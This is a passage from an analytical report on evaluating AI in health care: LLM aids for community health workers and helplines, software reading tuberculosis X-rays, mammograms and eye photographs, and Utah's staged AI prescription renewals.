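The design avoids a problem in the written questions, since nobody tidies up the visit beforehand. But the panel bases its main judgement on the transcript, which puts the worker at a disadvantage. Suppose she refers the girl because she can see the skin pulling in between the girl's ribs with each breath, but says only "take her to the health centre". The transcript doesn't mention the ribs, so the panel and the LLM may both conclude that the girl could have stayed at home, and the worker's correct decision would count as a mistake. Menon and colleagues partly address this with a second comparison, in which the panel also sees how the patient was doing after 5 or 14 days and any report from the health centre.

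The researchers chose 800 visits to detect a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points. They expected a gap that large because, on the written questions, they took general practitioners to be right 73% of the time and the best LLMs about 91%. They then used the general practitioners' figure as a stand-in for community workers' referrals. Ratings of written advice are a rough guide to decisions about real patients, and if the true gap is 8 points, the study could easily miss it. The study also leaves out emergencies, for good ethical reasons, though missed referrals do the most harm to those patients.

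The study's results were due in September 2025, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). The non-profit's programme page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists the protocol but no results. PATH had hoped to move on by the end of 2025 to a full trial of a tool that workers could see.

Rwanda has agreed to test AI in more than 50 clinics as part of Horizons1000, a two-year, $50 million programme through which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI aim to support 1,000 African clinics. Andrew Muhire, a ministry official, said the technology would strengthen clinical judgement and not replace it, according to Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients, against a recommended four. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that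 built the app for collecting the workers' questions, warned that tools without Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care. The ratings suggest that current models can handle written Kinyarwanda, so speech is probably the bigger obstacle.

### India's telemedicine service

India has the largest co-pilot in public use. Its telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, connects health workers at local centres with doctors elsewhere, which accounts for over 93% of its use, according to IMPRI's *eSanjeevani*. In the rest, patients call a doctor directly from home.

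When a mother takes her daughter to a local centre, staff enter the girl's symptoms in a structured form that works in several languages. An AI model uses the form to draft a list of possible diagnoses and treatments for the doctor, who then talks to the mother over a telemedicine link and makes the decision. Wadhwani AI, which developed the tool, says it covers 31 diagnoses, so an illness outside that list can't appear among the suggestions.

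The doctor also relies heavily on the form. She can ask more questions, and some centres have diagnostic devices that send her readings, but she can't physically examine the girl. If the worker entered "cough" and nothing about fast breathing, both the model and the doctor start from a record that suggests a cold.

Official figures for eSanjeevani are easy to misread as measures of AI use. At the AI summit in February 2026, India's health secretary, Punya Salila Srivastava, described the service as powered by AI-assisted decision support and said it had enabled over 449 million consultations, ETV Bharat reported. That total includes consultations held before the AI was introduced. The government told Parliament that the 282 million consultations held from the tool's introduction to November 2025 benefited from standardised data capture, meaning the form. The AI suggestions helped in only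 about 4% of these, by the government's count. Wadhwani AI's page gives a lower figure of 234 million consultations, dated January 2026, two months after the government's count.

These numbers don't measure whether doctors changed a diagnosis because of the tool, or whether the change was right. The preprint *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani* describes a prospective study of the tool in use and argues that most Western systems don't suit Indian conditions. An independent evaluation would need to compare consultations with and without the tool's suggestions, judged by someone who doesn't know which consultations had them.

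The service is unusually well placed to run a randomised trial. It handled about 290,000 consultations a day over the period the government reported. If the software showed suggestions to a random half of doctors, the service could enrol more than 100,000 patients, the number the Kenyan researchers thought necessary, in less than a day. Phoning the patients afterwards would take far longer, and many might not answer. Even without those calls, the ministry could learn at little cost whether doctors who see the suggestions prescribe fewer antibiotics or refer more children.

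Another Indian tool predicts which people with tuberculosis will do badly, and the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reports a 27% decline in adverse outcomes since the tool was introduced. Better drugs, earlier diagnosis or changes in who enters the programme could also have caused a decline, so measuring the tool's effect requires a comparison with similar districts that didn't have it.

### Agreement in Uganda

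Kenya and Uganda already have electronic records to which AI could be added. By April 2025, 106,320 community health workers in Kenya and 16,297 in Uganda used them for guidance, according to Medic (2025), the non-profit behind the underlying software. Kenya's health ministry plans to work with Causal Foundry, a company in Barcelona, on managing health data, guiding clinical decisions and improving primary care services. Officials complain that workers' basic digital tools delay information that decision-makers need, iAfrica reports. The plan has no results yet.

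Medic is also working with Audere, another non-profit, and both governments on a narrower task, using AI to read rapid malaria tests. A worker does the test, which shows a line if the patient is infected, and photographs it for the software to interpret. Faint lines are easy to misread, and the photo lets the health ministry check a result that it would otherwise receive only as a ticked box.

Uganda's ministry has gone further with a pilot of AI-assisted fever surveillance in four districts, which may be part of the same effort. In the first phase, the community workers, known there as Village Health Teams, could not see the AI's conclusions. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports high agreement between the workers and the AI but gives no figure. In the second phase, the workers see the AI's output.

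Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a health worker reach the same decision. When each decision is a yes or a no, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. At 95% concordance, the AI's error rate is therefore within 5 percentage points of the worker's. If the worker is wrong in 2% of cases, the AI is wrong in at most 7%, but if the worker is wrong in 20%, the AI is wrong in 15% to 25%.

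Agreement with a health worker is a worse measure of a program's accuracy when the illness is rare. Suppose 1,000 people with fever take a malaria test and 50 are infected. The worker finds 40 of the 50 and correctly clears the 950 who are not infected. A program that called every test negative would agree with her 960 times out of 1,000 but miss every infection. The program and the worker could also agree often because both miss the same faint lines on the tests.

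The silent first phase did have an advantage. The workers couldn't copy the AI, so any agreement came from two separate judgements. In the second phase, they can copy it. If agreement then rises from 90% to 97%, the workers may have learned to read faint lines, or they may have started copying the AI instead of reading the test themselves. Telling these apart requires a third source, such as a laboratory test or an expert panel that examines the same photos.

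Looking only at the disagreements would also help, because the AI can change only those cases. At 95% concordance there are 50 in every 1,000. If the laboratory finds that the AI was right in 40 of them, showing workers its answer is worthwhile, but if it was right in only 15, showing it would do harm whenever workers deferred to it. Checking 50 photos costs much less than checking 1,000, though it can't reveal errors that the worker and the AI both make.

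Many projects stop before reaching this point. At a meeting during the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual gathering of member states, the non-profits Living Goods and CARE blamed digital systems that can't exchange data, poor records and incomplete rules (Nkosi, 2026, *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*). They want governments to fund improvements in these areas first. By that reasoning, Rwanda's app without AI would be a sensible start.

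### One message to a helpline

Helplines mainly answer questions, so AI that drafts replies suits them well. South Africa's MomConnect and Kenya's PROMPTS serve pregnant women and new mothers, and India's ASHABot serves community health workers known as ASHAs. All three combine automatic replies with staff who answer some of the questions.

Suppose the girl's mother texts such a service at nine in the evening to say that her daughter has coughed for two days and is breathing fast. If the sorting software flags fast breathing as a danger sign, the message goes to the top of a nurse's list. Otherwise it joins the routine queue. An LLM then drafts a reply from material the ministry has approved, and the nurse sends the draft, edits it or writes her own. If the approved material doesn't cover the question, she gets the message without a draft.

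If a nurse must approve each reply, a mother who writes after the nurses have gone home will not get an answer until morning. The ministry could let the software reply at once to any message with a danger sign, using a fixed text that tells the family to go to a clinic. Some families would travel unnecessarily, but children with a reported danger sign would not have to wait overnight for a nurse to approve the reply.

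How long a ministry can keep having nurses approve every reply depends on staff time. Suppose a helpline gets 1,000 messages a day, and a nurse needs three minutes to write an answer or one minute to approve a draft. Writing all the answers takes 50 hours a day, and approving drafts takes about 17. If the software replaces nurses for 800 routine messages by sending its own replies, and nurses write the other 200, the total falls to 10 hours. But if ten messages a day describe an emergency and the software classes one of them as routine, no nurse will see it.

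Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors $9.17 to assess each LLM answer. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's community workers would cost over $13 million a year. At the price for Kinyarwanda, the LLM's answers would cost about $66,000 a year, so review would cost roughly 200 times as much. The researchers conclude that expert review can't be the long-term safeguard and want automated checks to be developed. A ministry could instead review one answer in twenty for about $700,000 a year.

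In a Nigerian trial, health workers phone a hotline and an AI answers by voice, which suits places with weak internet connections. No nurse approves the answers. One hundred health workers are taking part until the platform has logged about 3,000 patient encounters, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, and they also answer a satisfaction survey. The hotline is still a co-pilot because the health worker decides what to do with the answer.

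### When the reviewer is the person who asked

That leaves the community worker to catch the AI's mistakes, but she has often turned to it because she doesn't know the answer. A worker who isn't sure whether 44 breaths a minute is fast can't tell that a reply calling it normal is wrong. Her c, the share of wrong answers she corrects, may therefore be close to zero for the questions she asks.

According to PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a summary of expert discussions, people who have run such projects say that experienced clinicians saw the software as a secondary guide, so it mattered less to them whether the advice fitted local conditions, while community health workers needed output they could act on directly. This suggests that community workers are more likely to take the output as an instruction. Clinicians aren't safe from bad advice either. In *Safety of a large language model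 based clinical decision support* (2026), an LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

But workers don't always follow the tools' advice. Ngabonziza and colleagues cite experience in Kenya, where many community workers with phone-based tools still relied on their own judgement. The health workers in Kano also rejected most of the LLM's advice, both good and bad, so telling them to be more sceptical would probably make them reject more of both.

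Of the 600 Rwandan workers who used the app for four diseases, 98% said it had increased their confidence and the community's trust in them. allAfrica's *Uganda Deploys Ai Tools to Boost Community Tuberculosis Screening* reports that Achilles Katamba of Makerere University made a similar claim for a tuberculosis chatbot that Ugandan village workers use in four local languages. Greater trust can help persuade a family to travel to a clinic, but it also makes the family less likely to question a tool's advice, which is dangerous if the tool wrongly advises keeping a patient at home.

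Some workers would also need to learn how to use a smartphone before they could learn when to overrule its advice. In a survey before the Rwandan pilot, 32% couldn't make a call on a smartphone and 25% couldn't open its applications. After the pilot, 64% said workers had had too little training.

A ministry can reduce the danger by limiting what the AI may change. For example, it could let the AI add a referral but never cancel one. The girl would then go to the health centre if either the worker wanted to send her or the software flagged her breathing rate.

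Referring a child whenever either the worker or the software recommends it would catch more sick children but also cause more unnecessary trips. Suppose the worker refers 70% of the children who need it, the software flags 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Together they would refer 97%. But if the worker also refers 30% of the children who don't need it, and the software flags 20%, together they would send 44% of those children on an unnecessary trip. Rwanda introduced its app partly to reduce such trips, for which families pay fares and lose days of work. The ministry would have to decide how many unnecessary trips to accept for each sick child found. It could estimate both numbers in a silent trial if someone also examined the children.

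## Screening programmes that let software read images

A community worker who consults an AI still decides whether a child goes to the health centre, but screening programmes in several countries have given software part of such decisions. The software reads a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and its result determines who gets a further test or how many doctors look at the image.

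Software is better suited to reading images than to assisting with consultations. A screening programme uses it for one narrow question, such as whether an X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis. The software produces a score, and the programme sets the threshold above which a person needs follow-up. Because a high score leads to another test, a false alarm usually results in a sputum sample or an extra appointment rather than needless treatment. The software also receives the same image as a human reader, whereas the software at Penda received only what the officer had typed.

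Image readers are also scarce, and the work is monotonous. Radiologists in breast screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In many places, general practitioners or other staff with no training in radiology read chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

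### Tuberculosis: an X-ray, a score and a sputum test

Suppose the mother of the girl with pneumonia also has a cough and visits a tuberculosis screening tent at a market. A technician takes a digital X-ray of her chest, and within seconds the software scores it from 0 to 1. A higher score means that tuberculosis is more likely, though the score isn't a probability. If her score is above the programme's threshold, she coughs up sputum for a laboratory test that looks for the bacterium's genetic material, and she starts treatment only if that test is positive. If her score is below the threshold, she goes home, and where there is no radiologist, nobody reads her image. In this sorting design, the software replaces the human reader for everyone below the threshold.

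Since 2021, WHO's guideline has said that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the wording in a later guideline. WHO's specification for manufacturers, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, covers products "that can replace an interpreting radiologist". EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products had met WHO's performance standards by June 2025. The coughing girl could not use the service because WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15.

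WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how its expert panel reached the decision using three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. The evaluators set each product's threshold so that it found 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. The panel could not pool the results, but the ranges for software and people overlapped so much that it saw little difference. It also thought the comparison might understate the software's advantage, because the readers in the studies were probably more skilled than the staff who read X-rays in many clinics.

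The main drawback the panel named is that the software checks only for tuberculosis. Its score would not reveal a tumour on the mother's X-ray, which a radiologist could notice and report.

### Choosing the threshold

If software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have tuberculosis, it flags 45 of the 50 ill people and 30% of the other 9,950, which is 2,985. The laboratory then has to test 3,030 people instead of all 10,000, and finds 45 cases, or one for about every 67 tests.

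A programme can change these numbers by changing only the software's threshold. A lower threshold finds more ill people but also sends more healthy ones to the laboratory. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect among 52,835 people they X-rayed in Uganda, in tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs. The table applies their estimates for two thresholds to the same 10,000 people.

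| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found, of 50 | People sent for testing | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 70% | 45 | 3,030 | 67 |
| Uganda, threshold 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 45 | 1,677 | 37 |
| Uganda, threshold 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 40 | 557 | 14 |

The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 would find about five more people with tuberculosis but require 1,120 more tests, or roughly 200 for each extra case. That might be worthwhile for a programme with spare laboratory capacity but not for one with a backlog. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a WHO co-author, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the choice of threshold to the programme and advise against relying on one score everywhere.

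The Ugandan sensitivity figures depend on an assumption about people whom nobody tested. The researchers did not ask for sputum from the 83% of people X-rayed who scored below 0.1. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of this group, about 44 people, had tuberculosis. If the true share were 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, there would be about 130 cases, and sensitivity at the lower threshold would fall from 90% to 75%. Any programme that tests only the people its software flags can count its false positives but has almost no data on the cases it missed.

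A programme could test a random sample of the people it would otherwise send home. With 5,000 tests, the Ugandan team would have expected to find about 5 cases if the lower figure was right and about 15 if the higher one was, a large enough difference to distinguish between the two figures. But the study produced only 7,219 valid test results, so the extra tests would have added about 70% to the laboratory's work.

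A single threshold may also treat groups unequally. In Uganda, tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women, and older people more often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had a 2% chance of a positive test, while a woman of 40 or over had the same chance at a score of 0.89. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised the estimated sensitivity slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, without extra false alarms, and the software needs only the patient's age and sex to apply them. Scars from earlier tuberculosis can raise scores, and HIV can make the disease look different on an X-ray, so Nguyen and colleagues want programmes to check the software's performance in people with HIV or past tuberculosis too.

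### Field results from Manila and Delhi

Before a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila, adopted software to read X-rays, its radiologists screened people and sent about 35% of them for a sputum test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran 641 old X-rays through the software and chose a threshold of 25, on a scale from 0 to 100, that would refer slightly more. The laboratory could take only 30 samples a day from the project, and the truck screened up to 87 people, which limited referrals to 35%. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28.

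Eight months later, the team raised the threshold again, to 32. Data from the earlier period indicated that this would avoid 402 tests and miss 7 of 340 known cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340, or 26%, and a ministry that kept that setting would not have noticed. These figures leave out ill people who scored below 28 and were never tested.

In Manila, anyone with symptoms such as a cough lasting two weeks also gave a sample for laboratory testing whatever the score, and a radiologist could override a low score. One staff member rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it cleared some X-rays on which they could clearly see something. Confidence grew as the team looked at the data and adjusted the setting. The symptom rule is easier to copy because it needs no radiologist, and it would send the coughing mother for a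 test even if the software rated her X-ray as normal.

The meaning of the score can also change when the manufacturer updates the software. Experts told the Manila team that version 7 of its software would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. A programme that installs an update but keeps its old threshold may start missing more cases.

Delhi has used such software on a larger scale. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 168,568 people in the city's slum clusters had an X-ray at one of 3,566 screening camps, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). The software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 completed the laboratory test, and 877 had tuberculosis. That is about 19 tests per case, close to the 14 in the Ugandan calculation for a high threshold. If the 1,511 flagged people who never completed the test were as likely to have tuberculosis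 as those who did, about 79 of them had it. Following up with them would probably find more cases than any small change to the threshold.

Many of the 877 might not have come forward on their own. In India's national survey, more than 40% of people with confirmed tuberculosis had none of the symptoms that programmes usually ask about. X-rays can detect the disease in some of those people, and software lets a programme offer X-rays to everybody. But Delhi did not test the 150,000 people whom the software cleared, so its results can't show what share of cases the programme found.

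India is expanding the method. In March 2026 the government began a 100-day campaign with 2,000 hand-held X-ray devices, up from about 510 in the previous campaign, according to The Indian Express' *AI-powered TB screening, faster nutrition aid*. A technician takes the image and the software reads it, with a laboratory test to confirm the result. The evidence so far is mostly about the number of cases found and the cost per case. Nguyen and colleagues found limited evidence on survival or lasting cure, which depend on whether patients get and complete treatment.

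### Breast cancer: from two readers to one

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and they or their colleagues meet to settle difficult cases. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, describes the practice as accurate but labour-intensive. An older analysis found that a second reader detects about 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the women whose mammograms need a second reader.

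The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 at four sites in south-west Sweden, and the final analysis covers 105,915 of them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on the suspicious areas of the image.

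Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they showed radiologists the AI's score to make use of the bias it causes, a tendency to follow the machine. They expected readers to look harder at a mammogram rated 10 and to worry less about harmless shadows on one rated 2. This approach helps only if the scores are accurate.

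Among the first 80,000 women, the group screened with the software needed 46,345 readings and the group without it needed 83,231, a difference of 44.3%. In the software group, 92% of women had one reader instead of two, which alone would reduce readings by 46%. Consensus meetings added about 3,200 readings in each group, which made the saving slightly smaller. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved directly, but they estimate that, at 50 mammograms an hour, it would be 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

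The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. Interval cancers, which a woman or her doctor finds between two screening rounds, tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, 18% more, is within that margin. At worst, the design would probably add about 3 interval cancers per 10,000 women, and it may well prevent some.

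The trial did not establish that using software to read mammograms prevents any interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction, but there were 82 cancers with the software and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, calls the reduction non-significant but still regards the trial as confirming a future role for AI in reading mammograms. Large and aggressive interval cancers were also rarer in the software group, though those counts are small too.

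Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In this trial, sensitivity means the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with the software and 262 of 355 without it. Random allocation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, but the software group had 65 more cases. Some of these are probably tumours that would otherwise have appeared at a later screening round, and finding those early is the purpose of the programme. Others may be growths that would never have caused illness, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

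A cautious calculation would leave out all 65. The software group would then have had 82 interval cancers out of 355, a sensitivity of 77%, and the gain would be about half that reported. The interim results give some reason for caution, because they included 60 cancers still confined to the milk ducts in the software group and 38 in the other, and such cancers don't always progress. Later screening rounds will help to settle this, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

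### Mammograms that no person reads

As long as one person reads every image, software can't cut the number of readings by more than half compared with two readers. A larger cut means leaving some mammograms unread by any person, and MASAI's interim figures show why this is tempting. Three-quarters of the women in the software group (30,464) had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Leaving these mammograms unread would have cut the total to about 16,000 readings, 81% fewer than with two readers, and the programme would still have found 238 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group.

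MASAI doesn't test that programme, however. Six is a small number, and another 30,000 women with low scores might have had two such cancers or thirteen. The single reader may have missed others, which would show up only as interval cancers. Radiologists also made 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 because the woman had reported a lump. A programme without readers would need another way to act on such reports, much as Manila did with coughs. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, said that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist read each image.

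*ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI alone beat radiologists in reader studies but performed about as well as they had in past readings from real screening programmes. An early simulation, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, found that if radiologists skipped the mammograms with the lowest AI scores, their workload would fall by 17%, but the skipped mammograms would include 1% of those with cancer. These results justify a trial in which software alone reads the lowest-scoring mammograms, but they don't justify adopting it everywhere, because a simulation on old images can't show how many of the cancers in the skipped mammograms would have surfaced before the next screening round.

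Human readers of low-score mammograms also make mistakes. One in twelve women recalled with scores of 1 to 9 had cancer, compared with half of those recalled with a score of 10. By the earlier reasoning about reviewers, a reader of low-score images has to be extremely selective to do more good than harm. But a breast screening programme may reasonably accept many needless recalls for each cancer found early, because the harm of a recall is often a worrying week and a second appointment.

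### From the Swedish trial to national programmes

Routine programmes in Germany and Denmark have reported similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and the number of readings dropped by a third. Neither study randomised the women, so differences between the groups may account for part of the improvement.

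The United Kingdom has chosen to run its own trial, EDITH, first. The trial began inviting women in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 over three years at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A specialist will still see every scan. One group of women will have the usual two readers. In the second group, the software will rate the images before specialists see them, and in the third it will check the images after the specialists, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). The trial will therefore compare sorting with something close to checking on the same task and in the same health service, which few studies of AI in healthcare have done.

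Its size matters because interval cancers are rare. If the three groups are equal and cancers appear at the Swedish rates, each group will have about 360 to 410 interval cancers. If the true reduction were 12%, the uncertainty range would run from roughly 24% fewer cancers to 1% more. British women wait longer between screenings than Swedish women, at three years, so more interval cancers should appear and the estimate should be more precise. The staffing problem will continue in the meantime. unwire.hk, citing the Royal College of Radiologists, reports that more than a fifth of the country's breast radiology workforce will retire by 2030.

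### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any loss of sight. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes at regular intervals, and trained graders look for damage that needs a specialist. Most photographs show none, so the work is well suited to software that clears the normal ones. Scotland's programme has used an automated grader to do this for more than a decade.

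The largest independent comparison of current products used images from the English programme. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports that researchers working with the National Health Service ran about 1.2 million photographs from more than 200,000 screening visits through the software. Only eight of the 32 products they began with met the criteria for the final analysis. The newspaper's account comes from Remidio, which makes one of the eight. Remidio's software found 87% of people with damage that called for a referral, including about 97% of those with the most advanced form, and it could cut the work of human graders by up to 80%.

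If the software clears 800 of 1,000 people and no person looks at their photographs, about 16 of the 800 would still have referable damage, based on Remidio's figure that 98% of cleared people have none. Most of the 16 would have milder damage, because the software seldom misses the severe kind, and the next screening could find it. The newspaper also suggests that such software could allow longer intervals between examinations. A programme that lengthened the intervals and also left cleared photographs unchecked by a person would weaken this safeguard, because the people it missed would wait longer for their next screening.

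Finding damage helps only if the patient reaches a specialist. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (LSHTM, 2026) describes a randomised trial, in which the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine took part, where people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment as those who did not. They also waited less time between screening and that appointment, as 钛媒体's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* reports. Immediate results may be part of the reason, because staff can explain them and arrange the next visit while the patient is still there. Accuracy studies can't measure this benefit, which could outweigh a few points of sensitivity where many patients never receive their results. The researchers also stressed that screening can prevent blindness only if specialist care is within reach.

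Software can also reduce false alarms from an earlier test. In a trial of 276 patients whose eye photographs suggested swelling at the centre of the retina, one group went straight to a specialist, and the other first had a more detailed scan, which software read. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports that false-positive referrals were 24% with the extra step and 69% without it, and that every patient with swelling was referred. But only about 42 patients in the scan group had swelling, so the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%.

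### What carries over to a consultation

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes between using software to flag findings in images and using it for open-ended reasoning about a patient, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. A ministry that wants to extend the use of software from screening to consultations can't assume the same results, because much of the safety of screening came from the programme around the software.

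In Delhi, patients took tuberculosis drugs only after a laboratory test, never because of the software's score alone. A clinic that uses software to diagnose a feverish child has a quick test for malaria but no equally simple one for bacterial pneumonia, so a wrong diagnosis could lead directly to a wrong prescription.

Screening also deals mostly with healthy people, so a decision to clear someone is usually correct. WHO's panel noted that tuberculosis typically affects under 5% of people in screening and 10% to 20% of those who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. In the earlier example, software with 90% sensitivity missed 5 of 10,000 people screened. If 15% of 10,000 patients at a clinic had the disease, the same software would miss 150. The panel also considered missing a case ethically different when the person has come for help.

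Some parts of a consultation resemble image reading. When software reads the line on a malaria test, grades a photograph of a wound or counts breaths from a video, it answers one question about a standard input, and a programme can compare its answer with a reliable measurement. A ministry could hand over such tasks based on evidence like that for X-rays and leave the diagnosis to the clinical officer. The officer would then have a correct breathing rate in the record, which her plan for the girl had lacked.

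Diagnosis is harder to hand over to software than image screening, because somebody first has to decide what to ask. A language model's advice also lacks a score that a ministry has calibrated against thousands of confirmed cases, although Qazi and colleagues tested traffic-light signals in an attempt to supply one.

Screening programmes can also measure their errors afterwards. Sweden has a cancer registry, so the MASAI researchers could count the women whose cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed. No registry records the children who went home with a diagnosis of a cold but turned out to have pneumonia. A clinic has to find them itself, which is hard when most patients don't answer a follow-up call, as happened at Penda.

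## AI that prescribes for or advises patients directly

In tuberculosis screening, a laboratory test corrects most of the software's false alarms, but prescriptions have no similar laboratory check. When software renews a prescription, the patient keeps taking the drug. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a headache may act on the reply without speaking to anyone.

Utah is moving in stages towards letting AI renew prescriptions without a physician's review. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, calls this the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions online through an AI system from the company Doctronic. In August, a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

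A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend chosen rules for a company that wants to test AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, under the terms of the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, both sides signed the agreement in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

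### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. He opens a free account, and the company must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. An outside service verifies his identity, and he photographs his pill bottle. Image software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name matches his. The system then searches Surescripts, an American network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

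Next, the AI asks him what he takes the drug for, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, new symptoms, recent illnesses and blood tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the man can ask for a physician at any point. The system must also refer him to one if his answers conflict or suggest a complication. A renewal costs him $4.

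The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, meaning a drug that American law restricts because people may abuse it. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which includes antidepressants, contraceptive pills, asthma inhalers and blood thinners but no injections. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

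The system has less information about the man than his own doctor does. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) calls the Surescripts data a fill record, meaning a list of prescriptions filled, and a full health record a clinical narrative. The full record might show that his kidneys have weakened since his last prescription or that his blood pressure is now too low. Drug Topics (2026) includes a quote making the point that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the AI can't.

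The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to the health record. It argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because a covering clinician may approve a queue of them with little review, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply without the prescriber's approval. It also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and said a requirement would shut out many of the people the service is meant to help. It said Doctronic should instead encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why they decline.

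The memo acknowledges the weak point in this argument, which is that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. It relies on the drug list to limit the danger, describing the list as free of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and a heart-failure combination, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that both need blood tests for safe use. The memo itself proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews certain blood thinners.

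### Withdrawing the physicians

The agreement reduces human review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, as in the drafting design. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

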